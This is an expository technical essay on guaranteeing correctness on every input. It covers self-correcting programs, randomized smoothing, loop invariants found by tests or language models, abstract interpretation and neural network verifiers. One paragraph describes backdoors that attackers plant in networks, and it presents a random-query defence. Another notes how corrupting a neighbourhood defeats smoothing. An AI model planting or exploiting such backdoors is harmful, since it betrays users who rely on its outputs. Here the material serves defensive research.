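A program meant to compute a polynomial may contain errors, in which case the function it computes isn't a low-degree polynomial. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, showed how to turn such a program, if it is right on most inputs, into a procedure that is very likely to be right on any given input.

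Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, illustrates it with remainders. The function f(x) that gives the remainder when x is divided by R is linear, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) if sums wrap around at R. Suppose a program P gives the wrong remainder on at most one-fifth of inputs in some large range that also wraps around. To find f(x), we choose a random x₁ from the range, set x₂ = x − x₁, and compute P(x₁) + P(x₂). Whatever x is, x₁ and x₂ are each equally likely to be any number in the range. Each call therefore fails with probability at most 1/5, and the sum is wrong with probability at most 2/5. If we repeat this 1,000 times with fresh random numbers and take the most common answer, a standard bound puts the chance of error at about two in a billion.

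Suppose P returns 5 for the remainder of 100 divided by 7, when the correct answer is 2. If the random split is 37 + 63, the new procedure computes 2 + 0 = 2. But P still returns 5 when given 100 directly. The guarantee covers only the new procedure, which calls P many times but doesn't correct P itself.

Users can check that P is usually right without knowing any correct answers. Warmbrand's tester checks whether P(x₁ + x₂) = P(x₁) + P(x₂) on random pairs and whether P(z + 1) = P(z) + 1 on random numbers. The second test is needed because a program that always returns 0 would pass the first. Passing both tests shows only that P is right on most inputs, which is enough for the corrector to work.

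Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues (1991) extended the idea beyond linear functions in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions*. The best-known example is the permanent of an n × n matrix. To compute it, one takes every way of choosing one entry from each row with no two in the same column, multiplies the entries in each choice, and adds the products. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. Computing permanents of large matrices is believed to be intractable in general. According to lecture notes from MIT, Richard Lipton proved that computing them for typical matrices is essentially as hard as computing them for all matrices.

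Zhao (2007), in *Complexity of Computation Lecture 16*, gives a proof for arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number larger than n + 1. Suppose a procedure is right on more than 1 − 1/(3n + 3) of all matrices, which is about 97% when n = 10. To find the permanent of X,

1. choose a random matrix Y;
2. run the procedure on X + tY for n + 1 different nonzero values of t;
3. find the polynomial in t of degree at most n that passes through the results, and read off its value at t = 0.

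The permanent of X + tY is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so n + 1 correct values determine it. Its value at t = 0 is the permanent of X. Each of the n + 1 matrices X + tY is uniformly random, whatever X is. The procedure therefore errs on each with probability below 1/(3n + 3), so all n + 1 results are right with probability above 2/3. Repeating the whole calculation and taking the majority answer brings the probability of a correct answer as close to 1 as one likes.

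For the matrix above, let Y have rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and let arithmetic wrap around at 11. The permanents at t = 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 4 and 0. For a quadratic q, q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3), which gives −12, or 10 after wrapping around. This is the correct permanent of X, found without running the procedure on X.

Such an argument is called a worst-case to average-case reduction because it reduces solving every case to solving typical ones. Many problems have no known reduction of this kind. Zhao's counterexample is 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain type of logical formula can be true. For some natural distributions of random formulas, a fast program can usually decide this, but few researchers expect to find a fast program that works on every formula.

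*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies self-correction to networks with backdoors, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants and can trigger at will. Some backdoors are so well hidden that finding them would require breaking standard encryption. The method queries the network at random points, each of which follows the distribution of ordinary data, and combines the answers without looking for the backdoor. An attacker who corrupted the network around one chosen input gains little, because the queries rarely land there. The method assumes almost nothing about the network beyond good average accuracy, but the true answers must be close to, for example, a linear function or a low-degree polynomial. The right response to a chatbot prompt follows no obvious rule of that kind.

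### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also wraps a network in a new procedure. It needs no structure in the task, but its guarantee covers only a ball around each input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) takes any classifier f and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of its input. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to the noisy input.

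Let p be the probability that f gives the top class when the noise is centered on x. An attacker now shifts x by a vector δ of length ‖δ‖. How far can the top class's probability fall? Since we know nothing about f except p, we have to assume the worst arrangement of f's answers. Cohen and colleagues show that this is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the attacker moving straight toward it. The center of the noise starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations inside the boundary, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The shift uses up ‖δ‖/σ of those standard deviations, so the probability of the top class is still at least

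Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above one-half, which keeps the top class in first place, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. After a shift of length 1, the top class still has a probability of at least about 63%. If we also know that no other class has a probability above q, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

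Smoothing works because averaging over noise limits how fast a class's probability can change with x. Cohen and colleagues note that for any f, Φ⁻¹ of that probability is 1/σ-Lipschitz in x. With σ = 0.5, K is 2, and dividing 2.33 by 2 gives 1.16 again.

The certificate covers g, so the original network f may still give wrong answers inside the ball, even at x itself. The certificate also guarantees only that g's answer is constant within the ball, and that answer may be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat smoothing by corrupting f throughout a neighborhood, since most of the noisy copies then receive the wrong label.

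Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each input. They allow each certificate a 0.1% chance of being false, so 50,000 certificates could include 50 false ones on average. Even if all the copies of an input agree, the bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), by the same formula as for a clean test run, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ.

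On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Correct and certified | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Correct without an attack | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |

These radii are small. A change of length 1 could alter 100 pixel values by 25 each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Still, the 37% at radius 1 is well above the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues reported in 2026, though their guarantee is deterministic and has no chance of a false certificate.

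### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, describe smoothing as the most widely used probabilistic method of certification, because it scales to large networks. They see its main weakness as using one noise level for every input. Low noise can't certify large radii, and high noise reduces accuracy at small ones. They use one smoothed model to choose the noise level for each input and another to classify it. This is sound only if the chosen level stays constant throughout the certified ball, so they certify the choice too and take the smaller of the two radii. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, certified accuracy rose by a relative 15.6% to 20.0% over earlier methods of this type at radii from 0.5 to 1. The method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

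Certification still takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) puts it at over 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 samples each. It replaces most of this sampling with a second network that predicts the result, and uses a one-time statistical calibration to turn the predictions into radii. Such calibration normally gives a guarantee averaged over inputs like those in the calibration set, so it would weaken the claim about any particular input.

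A small change to the procedure can also invalidate the theorem. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that discard some noisy copies, such as those on which the network has low confidence, and count only the remaining votes. If a system discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest vote for one class, the proof applies to the 9% of all noisy copies that those votes represent.

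Their simplest counterexample has one input coordinate and σ = 1. The system keeps only noisy values below −1, which it labels 0, and above 1, which it labels 1. At x = −0.1, label 0 wins 57.6% of the surviving votes, which gives a radius of 0.19 under the usual formula. But the answer changes at zero, only 0.1 away. Using each label's share of all the noisy copies, including the discarded ones, gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found answers that changed inside the supposed radii of a publicly released filter.

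### Why samples cannot supply the property

All these theorems rely on a premise that covers every input. The symmetry equation has to hold for every x and g, and the Lipschitz inequality for every pair of inputs. The premise is therefore a worst-case claim, and a finite set of test runs can't establish it. The steepest slope between any two tested inputs is only a lower bound on K, but a certificate needs an upper bound. A narrow spike between the test points could raise K far above that lower bound without changing any test result.

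Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, show how large the gap between average and worst-case error can be. They trained a network on 1,000 samples of a function with one input. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as big. They then proved a lower bound on the number of samples needed to reconstruct an unknown network to within 1/1,024 on every input. For networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of up to 45 neurons and no weight larger than 2, the bound is about 10^160. It holds even if each sample is chosen based on the earlier ones. If a small average error is enough, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

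Their theorem applies to someone who sees only a network's inputs and outputs. Someone with the weights can multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants or check that a matrix is orthogonal. The property can also come from the architecture, as in LipNeXt, or from a change to the system, as in smoothing. Self-correction also changes the system, but it relies on the task being linear or low-degree. Warmbrand's tester uses samples, but they only show that P agrees with a linear function on most inputs. The corrector is needed to extend the result to every input.

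An explanation can suggest which property to look for, but trained networks seldom have such properties exactly. An approximate property is enough if the deviation can be bounded on every input. Suppose a network is approximately symmetric under a group that can move any input to any other, and a proof from the weights shows that departures from exact symmetry change the difference between two logits by at most 0.5. If that difference is 3 on one input, it is at least 2.5 on every input.

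## From patterns in test runs to program invariants

Test runs can suggest which property of a program to try to prove, though they can't prove that it holds on every input. Researchers in program verification have long looked for patterns in a program's ordinary runs and then tried to prove from the code that every run follows them.

### Loop invariants

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare described how programmers try a program on various cases, fix what goes wrong, and eventually believe that it will always work. He wanted them instead to prove that if a precondition holds when the program starts, a postcondition holds when it finishes. For a routine that divides x by y, the postcondition is that x equals the remainder plus y times the quotient, and that the remainder is less than y.

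Loops make this difficult, because a program can go around a loop any number of times and no list of test runs covers them all. A loop invariant is a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. To prove a postcondition from a candidate invariant, one has to show that

1. the candidate is true when the program first reaches the loop, given the precondition;
2. if the candidate is true and the loop runs once more, it is still true afterwards;
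3. when the loop ends, the candidate implies the postcondition.

A statement that meets the first two conditions is an inductive invariant. It is true before the first pass through the loop, therefore after the first pass, therefore after the second, and so on.

Consider a loop that adds up successive odd numbers. It starts with i = 0 and s = 0, and as long as i < n it runs

s := s + 2i + 1; i := i + 1,

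where := gives the variable on the left the value on the right. In a test run, s is 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 when i is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which suggests that s = i². This is true at the start, since 0 = 0². If it is true before a pass, the pass changes s to i² + 2i + 1 = (i + 1)² and i to i + 1, so it is true again. The pattern came from five observations, but the algebra covers every pass.

Proving the postcondition s = n² also requires the invariant i ≤ n. The loop ends when i ≥ n, which on its own would allow i to be n + 3. If n is a non-negative integer, i ≤ n is inductive because the loop body runs only when i < n. So i = n when the loop ends, and s = n².

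Hoare's guarantee applies only if the program finishes. His division routine subtracts y from x repeatedly, so with y = 0 it runs forever, and the guarantee is true but useless. To prove that a program finishes, Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, finds a quantity that falls at every step and can't fall forever, such as n − i in the odd-number loop.

Floyd attaches a statement to every connection in a program's flowchart, then checks for each command that if the statement before it is true, the statement after it must be true as well. He pointed out that a programmer would need to supply statements only at the entrances and at one point in each innermost loop, since a machine could work out the others and try to prove them all. Finding the statements for the loops, called loop invariants, is still the hard part, and no algorithm can do it for every program.

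### False patterns and true ones that resist proof

A pattern can fit many tests and still be false. The number n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 40 × 41 + 41 = 41². The pattern also fails at every positive multiple of 41. An attempt to prove it by induction fails at the second condition, because one value being prime doesn't imply that the next one is. The step from 39 to 40 is a counterexample, since 1,601 is prime and 1,681 isn't.

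Other patterns are true but fail the same condition. Let x and y start at 0, and let each pass run

x := x + y; y := y + 1.

The values of x are 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, so x is never negative. But x ≥ 0 is not inductive. If x = 0 and y = −1, it is true before the pass and false after it. No run reaches this state, but x ≥ 0 doesn't rule it out. Adding y ≥ 0 fixes the proof, because if neither number is negative before a pass, the new values, x + y and y + 1, aren't negative either.

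In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley calls a state such as x = 0, y = −1 a counterexample to induction. More testing would never find one, because test runs visit only states that the program can reach. A solver can find one from the code by searching for values that satisfy the statement before a pass and violate it afterwards.

In this loop, one can prove y ≥ 0 first and then use it to prove x ≥ 0. Bradley gives another loop where proving the invariants one at a time fails. Both x and y start at 1, and each pass replaces both with x + y. The conjunction of x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1 is inductive, but neither is inductive alone, because proving that a pass preserves either one requires assuming the other.

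### Daikon and the test of its guesses

Daikon automatically guesses a program's invariants. While the program runs its tests, Daikon records the values of variables at chosen points, such as the start and end of each procedure. It then checks these values against a fixed list of forms, including x = a, a ≤ x ≤ b, x ≤ y and z = ax + by + c, for every set of one, two or three variables. It discards a candidate after a single violation. For each remaining candidate, it calculates the probability that the pattern would appear by chance in random data, and reports the pattern only if this probability is low enough.

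Daikon produces a list of likely invariants, which later runs may violate. In *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants*, Nimmer and Ernst (2001) therefore passed this list to ESC/Java, a tool that checks Java code without running it. In *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications* (2002), they measured how many of the likely invariants ESC/Java could confirm.

They used eleven programs of 28 to 1,031 lines, among them textbook data structures, a class from the Java standard library and a program that finds driving directions. They inserted Daikon's guesses into each program and edited them as little as possible until ESC/Java accepted both the invariants and the claim that the program would have no run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array. ESC/Java verified 530 of the guesses and failed to verify 24. It also needed 55 invariants that Daikon had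 not reported. This gives

precision = 530 / (530 + 24) = 96%,

recall = 530 / (530 + 55) = 91%.

Most of the 24 were true statements that ESC/Java couldn't prove. Most of the 55 were of kinds that Daikon doesn't check for. For example, the rule for a queue that wraps around the end of its array has several nested cases, which makes it more complicated than anything on Daikon's list.

These figures are for test suites that Nimmer and Ernst had improved. Some of the original suites called each procedure only three or four times, so patterns that held only by chance in the tests looked like invariants. In the tests of polynomial division, for example, every negative coefficient had a numerator of −1. Daikon reported this as a rule, ESC/Java couldn't verify it, and the failure showed which tests to add. Another false pattern led to the discovery of a bug. Daikon reported that a list never contained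 empty entries when the program converted it to text. The tests had run all the code without trying such an entry, and the conversion crashed on one.

Tests that ran a whole system tended to produce good invariants immediately. Tests that targeted the boundary cases of one component did worse, partly because they used the component in ways the application never would. So ordinary runs were a better source of guesses than unusual ones, although a guarantee has to cover unusual cases.

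ESC/Java is not sound. It ignores arithmetic overflow and assumes that every loop runs at most once, so it could accept a statement that becomes false on a loop's second iteration. The 96% is the share of guesses that passed a good but imperfect check, so some of the 530 could be false.

### Guess-and-check without test runs

Researchers call this approach guess-and-check, and the guesses don't have to come from test runs. Houdini, which Flanagan and Leino (2001) presented in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, starts from a long list of guesses. It assumes they are all true, discards any that the checker can't prove under that assumption, and repeats this with the rest until it has none left to discard.

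For the earlier loop with x and y, suppose the candidates are x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, y ≤ 5 and y ≠ 7. All four hold in any run of up to five passes. In the first round, y ≤ 5 fails because a pass can take y from 5 to 6. The candidate y ≠ 7 survives only because y ≤ 5 is still assumed in that round. Without that assumption, a pass can take y from 6 to 7, so y ≠ 7 fails in the second round. The other two survive the third round and are inductive together.

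Houdini only removes candidates. If y ≥ 0 had been missing from the list, Houdini would have discarded x ≥ 0, even though it is true.

Galeotti, Furia and colleagues get candidates by systematically altering the postcondition. In the odd-number loop, replacing n with i in s = n² gives the invariant we need. Their system uses automatically generated tests to throw out bad candidates quickly and keeps those that a static checker can prove. They applied it to 28 methods, containing 39 loops in total, from Java's standard utilities.

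### Learning from an impossible failure

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement adds facts instead of removing them. A tool first builds a simplified version of the program that tracks only a few facts and allows everything the real program can do, and usually more. If the simplified version can never violate the property, neither can the program. If the simplified version has a path that violates it, the tool tests whether the real program could follow that path. If so, the tool has found a bug. Otherwise, it adds a fact that excludes the path and tries again.

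If the simplified version of the x and y loop tracks only whether x is negative, y can take any value, so a single pass can make x negative. The real program can't do this from x = y = 0. Once the tool also tracks whether y is negative, no failing path remains.

Interpolation is a way to find the missing fact. It splits an impossible path in two and looks for a statement that follows from the first part, contradicts the second, and mentions only the variables that the two parts share. Suppose the path runs the loop once from the start and then once more, ending with x negative. After the first pass, x = 0 and y = 1. For the second pass to make x negative, x + y would have to be below zero. Three possible interpolants are

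- x = 0 and y = 1, which describes only this path;
- x + y ≥ 0, which is more general but not inductive, since a pass takes x = 5, y = −4 to x = 1, y = −3;
- x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, which is the inductive invariant.

One path can therefore lead to a proof about all paths, but the path doesn't determine which generalization is right. In the version Bradley describes, each interpolant defines a set that contains every state reachable in one more step. If a set is too broad, the algorithm uses longer paths to compute a tighter one. The proof is complete when a step adds no new states.

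### Invariants that language models propose

In recent work, language models supply many of the guesses. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) asks a model for one candidate invariant per program, then checks whether the candidate is true in every run and whether the target property follows when the candidate is assumed. The paper proves that if a sound verifier confirms both, the property holds regardless of how the model produced the candidate.

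A candidate also has to be useful. One of their examples requires a proof that x is not 700. The invariant x > 0 is true but doesn't rule out 700, whereas "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" does, because 700 leaves remainder 0.

Wei and colleagues tested nine models on 866 tasks from a software verification competition. With the best model, GPT-5.2, the verifier confirmed 710 invariants, but most of them made little difference to which tasks it could solve. With a limit of 60 seconds per task, the invariants let the verifier solve 21 tasks that it couldn't solve alone. With a limit of 500 seconds, that number fell to one. The researchers examined 50 timeouts from the three best models and found that only 7 involved a wrong invariant. In 19 the model had repeated the property to be proved, in 4 it had nearly done so, and in 9 it had proposed something trivial. The invariants helped more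 on a separate set of hard problems, none of which the verifier alone had solved in ten minutes. With GPT-5.2's invariants, it solved 24 of them.

*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what to do when a check fails. In its example, the variable a starts at 0 and goes up or down by one on each of m passes through a loop, while a counter j starts at 1 and goes up by one each pass. The goal is to prove that a ends between −m and m. A model correctly proposed that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, but left out the bound j ≤ m + 1. The verifier confirmed the proposed invariants but couldn't derive the goal from them.

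When the researchers told the model only that its invariants were insufficient, it replaced the good one with the goal, which isn't inductive. So they asked it to write out its proof and had a solver check each step. In one step, the model had derived j = m + 1 from j > m, which doesn't follow. Once they pointed to this step, the model added the missing bound and the proof succeeded.

With GPT-4.1, this method solved 445 of 460 C programs in at least one of five attempts, and 93.1% of all attempts succeeded. About 41% of the successes needed feedback. For 140 of the programs, the model's first answer was wrong in all five attempts. Two earlier tools, which give the model counterexamples instead, solved 414 and 409 programs.

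Other groups use the same division of labor. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the ESBMC verifier, describes a pipeline that keeps the invariants a solver can prove and returns the rest to the model. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) reports solving every problem in the established Code2Inv benchmark and credits this mainly to reasoning models.

Guess-and-check can also prove that a program fails. Jiang (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving*, gives a loop that first violates its specification after 1,000 passes, so a shorter test would find nothing wrong. A model proposes summaries of many passes, such as "the first 500 passes add 1,000 to x". A solver accepts a summary only if the program can make every change of state it describes, and it can build the proof from changes over fewer passes that it has already confirmed. Two summaries of 500 passes then lead to the violation. Jiang's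 system settled 228 of 260 problems that a leading solver had not solved in 30 minutes. In 42 of these it proved a violation, compared with 22 when it could not use such summaries.

These programs are small. Li and colleagues used only programs with one function and one loop, and those in Wei and colleagues' set average 52 lines. But stronger models are now available than the ones tested, so this approach would probably succeed more often today.

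### What carries over to neural networks

The source of a guess doesn't matter if the check is sound, so ESC/Java's assumption about loops matters more than Daikon's mistakes. A researcher could therefore study a network on ordinary prompts, propose an explanation, and use a prover to check whether it holds on every input.

Floyd's method could also be applied to a neural network by attaching a statement to the activations between each pair of consecutive layers and proving that if the statement before a layer holds, so does the one after it. The number of layers is fixed, so a proof about a single output requires no induction. But a language model writing a long reply repeats its computation for each token, which is a loop.

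A failed check can show what such a proof is missing. In ARC's example of a curve-detecting neuron, the check would fail on activations in which another neuron cancels the signal. If a real input produces those activations, the claim is false. If no real input does, the proof needs another fact that excludes them, just as the proof about x needed y ≥ 0. A timeout is less informative because the claim may be true but hard to prove.

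However, trained networks often lack much of what makes this work for programs. All the programs in these studies came with a definite property to prove. Li and colleagues' programs contain written assertions, and Nimmer and Ernst could rely on Java's definition of a run-time error. A language model has no obvious specification, so a prover could confirm many true statements about one without showing that it is safe.

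Tools can also check parts of a program separately. ESC/Java examines one procedure at a time and assumes that the others meet their stated specifications. Nimmer and Ernst give this as a reason to expect similar results on larger systems. A transformer's components are harder to separate because each one's output depends on the earlier ones.

Even listing candidate invariants is harder for a neural network than for an ordinary program. A procedure usually has a handful of named variables, but a residual stream with 1,000 coordinates has about 166 million sets of three, and a single coordinate rarely means anything. Sparse autoencoder features could serve as the variables, but the proof would also have to bound their reconstruction error.

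Finally, s = i² holds exactly in the odd-number loop, but a sound checker would reject the claim that the two coefficients in ARC's ten-parameter network are equal. The checker could confirm only that their difference lies within a stated range.

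## Abstract interpretation and neural network certification

A tool can compute facts that are true in every run of a program, rather than guessing an invariant and then checking it. Abstract interpretation does this by running the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of individual values. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented it as a single framework for program analyses that had seemed unrelated. The leading tools for certifying neural networks now work in a similar way.

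### Abstract values and soundness

A very simple form of abstract interpretation tracks only signs. Its abstract values are "negative", "zero", "positive" and "any", and each stands for a set of numbers. A negative number times a positive one is negative, so the analysis can determine that −31 × 17 is negative without computing the product. A negative number plus a positive one can have any sign, so the analysis returns "any", which is correct but imprecise.

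Write γ(a) for the set of concrete values that the abstract value a stands for. An abstract version F of an operation f is sound if, for every abstract value a,

f(x) is in γ(F(a)) for every x in γ(a).

The abstract result therefore contains every concrete result, though it may contain others. Two sound steps in a row are also sound, because everything the first step can produce lies in the set that the second step starts from. So researchers can prove soundness once for each type of layer and then analyze any network built from those layers. If the final set contains no bad output, no input in the starting set leads to one. If it does contain a bad output, the analysis is inconclusive, because the network may not be able to produce that output.

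In the earlier loop, x and y start at 0 and each pass runs x := x + y and y := y + 1. If the abstract values are intervals, the range of y grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] and so on forever. Cousot and Cousot gave ways to end such infinite sequences early. In one, a bound that keeps growing is replaced by infinity, which here gives x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. Any pass that starts in this set also ends in it, so the set is an inductive invariant, and the analysis requires no test runs to find it.

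### Tracking probabilities instead of possibilities

An abstraction can be accurate on average without being sound. Probabilistic abstract interpretation records how likely each abstract value is. Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) apply it to neural networks in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* and describe it as "not safe" but closer to the average case.

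Their first example uses the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The two inputs are whole numbers from −3 to 3, with all 49 pairs equally likely, and each of two neurons computes the ReLU of their sum. Tracking only signs, the method correctly gives a probability of 4/7 that both neurons are zero and 3/7 that both are positive, since 28 of the pairs have a sum of zero or less. Interval analysis would show only that each neuron's output is between 0 and 6.

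But before it can apply a layer, the method has to turn signs back into numbers, which it does by spreading each category's probability evenly over its members. Suppose the inputs are always 3 and −1. Their sum is 2, so both neurons are always positive. The method records only that one input is positive and the other negative. Of the nine such pairs, three have a positive sum, so it assigns probability 1/3 to something that always happens. Ordinary sign analysis would give "any" for the sum, which is less informative but true.

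The difference comes from how the two frameworks convert between concrete and abstract values. In the classical framework, the abstraction of a set always contains the set. Zhang and Wiklicky instead use the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which gives a least-squares estimate.

They also apply the method to a classifier of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible values, so there are far too many possible images to try them all. They divide the image into 16 blocks and make each block entirely dark or entirely bright, which leaves 2^16 = 65,536 patterns. They can weight each pattern by how often it occurs in the training set. They report, for example, that a bright top-left corner makes the network more likely to answer "3". But each pattern stands for an enormous number of real images, and an error on one of them would not change the analysis.

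### Three ways to bound a small network

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, so its output is between 0 and 1 when x is between −1 and 1. How close can a tool get to this range without using the fact that f(x) = |x|?

Interval bound propagation gives each neuron a lowest and a highest value. Both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) lie in [0, 1], so the method bounds their sum to [0, 2]. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the intervals don't record that both neurons receive the same x.

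A zonotope does record this. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points one can reach from a center by moving along each of several directions by any amount from −1 to 1. Call the amounts e₁, e₂ and so on, and let x = e₁. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) always lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. A new amount for each neuron covers the possible positions within that band:

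ReLU(x) = 1/4 + e₁/2 + e₂/4,

ReLU(−x) = 1/4 − e₁/2 + e₃/4.

When we add these, e₁ cancels and leaves 1/2 + e₂/4 + e₃/4, which is between 0 and 1. This is the exact range.

CROWN-style methods use a separate straight line for each neuron's upper and lower bound, and work backwards from the output to the input. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2, so

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

For the lower bound, ReLU(z) ≥ αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. With slopes α₁ and α₂ for the two neurons, f(x) ≥ (α₁ − α₂)x. Equal slopes give the true minimum of 0, while slopes of 1 and 0 give only −1. Because every choice of slopes is sound, a tool can adjust them to get the best bound without risking a false certificate. Adjusting the slopes is one of the main techniques in α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 neural network verification competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International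 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

A tool certifies a classifier by using such bounds to prove that the margin is positive throughout a region of inputs. The tool analyzes the whole network, so there is no remainder to bound separately.

The approximation error in a ReLU network comes from neurons whose input can be positive or negative within the region. The other neurons, called stable, either output zero or pass their input on. A small region leaves more neurons stable, which is one reason these tools work best on small regions. More elaborate bounds are not always tighter. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN certified more than interval bounds did on small models but less on the first attention layer of GPT-2.

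### Branch and bound

Linear bounds are not always exact. Let

g(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y),

with x and y both between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 2. Intervals give 4, since each neuron can reach 2. The linear upper bounds give (x + y + 2)/2 + (x − y + 2)/2 = x + 2, which can be as high as 3.

The line used here is already the tightest upper bound on a single ReLU that any convex region allows, so a different line would not help. At x = 1 and y = 0, both neurons output 1, but a method that encloses each neuron separately has to allow both to output 1.5. This limit is called the convex relaxation barrier. Overcoming it requires analyzing several neurons together or dividing the problem into cases.

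Branch and bound divides it into cases. To prove that g is always below 2.5, a tool can split on the sign of x + y:

1. If x + y ≤ 0, the first neuron is zero and the second is at most 2, so g is at most 2.
2. If x + y ≥ 0, the first neuron equals x + y, but the bound on g is still 3. The tool splits this case again.
   - If x − y ≥ 0, then g = 2x, which is at most 2.
   - If x − y ≤ 0, then g = x + y, which is at most 2.

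The three final cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. If the claim had been that g is always below 1.5, a search would have found the counterexample x = 1, y = 0.

For a ReLU network, enough splitting always gives a proof or a counterexample, because the network is linear once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed. But k unstable neurons can produce up to 2^k cases. Tools try to prune most of them, as in the first case above, which needed no split on x − y. They can also split the input region, which works well when there are few inputs. For example, splitting x at zero makes even plain intervals exact for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

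### Hard networks and badly matched domains

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and no known algorithm solves all such problems quickly.

A small construction that turns 3SAT into a question about a network shows why. Let each true-or-false variable be an input that is 0 or 1. The clause "a or b or not c" is false only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 for that assignment and 0 for the other seven. If we sum one such neuron for every clause, the total is zero exactly when the formula is true. To exclude fractions, we can also sum ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all the variables, since this term is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether both totals can be zero at once would also solve 3SAT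 quickly.

As with 3SAT itself, though, typical cases may be much easier than the hardest ones. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools settled all 100. Two others found a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula but couldn't show that any of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas was unsatisfiable.

Interval analysis can also fail badly on networks that are easy to understand. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies networks that read text one token at a time and update a fixed-size state. In one example, each update rotates a two-number state by 45 degrees, shrinks it to about 85% of its length, and adds a small input. Interval analysis encloses the rotated square of possible states in an upright square with sides about 1.41 times as long, so even after the shrinking,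 the computed box grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step. If the inputs are between −0.01 and 0.01, the true state stays within 0.05 of zero, but after 50 steps the box allows values up to about 227.

A disk doesn't grow when it rotates, so disks keep the bound below 0.05 forever. Mamba, a design of this kind, multiplies each part of its state by a number between 0 and 1 and never rotates it. Xie and Alanwar prove that for such updates, boxes lose no precision as steps accumulate, though they may lose some within a step. The abstract domain therefore has to suit the operation the network repeats.

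### What verifiers could do by 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The next year's competition had thirteen tools and 30 sets, and α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

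These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 problems:

| Claim | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice is acceptable over ranges of flight conditions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| A controller's safety certificate is valid for every state | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A sentence classifier's answer survives paraphrase | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
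| A CIFAR-100 image classifier's answer survives small pixel changes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| The same for the image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
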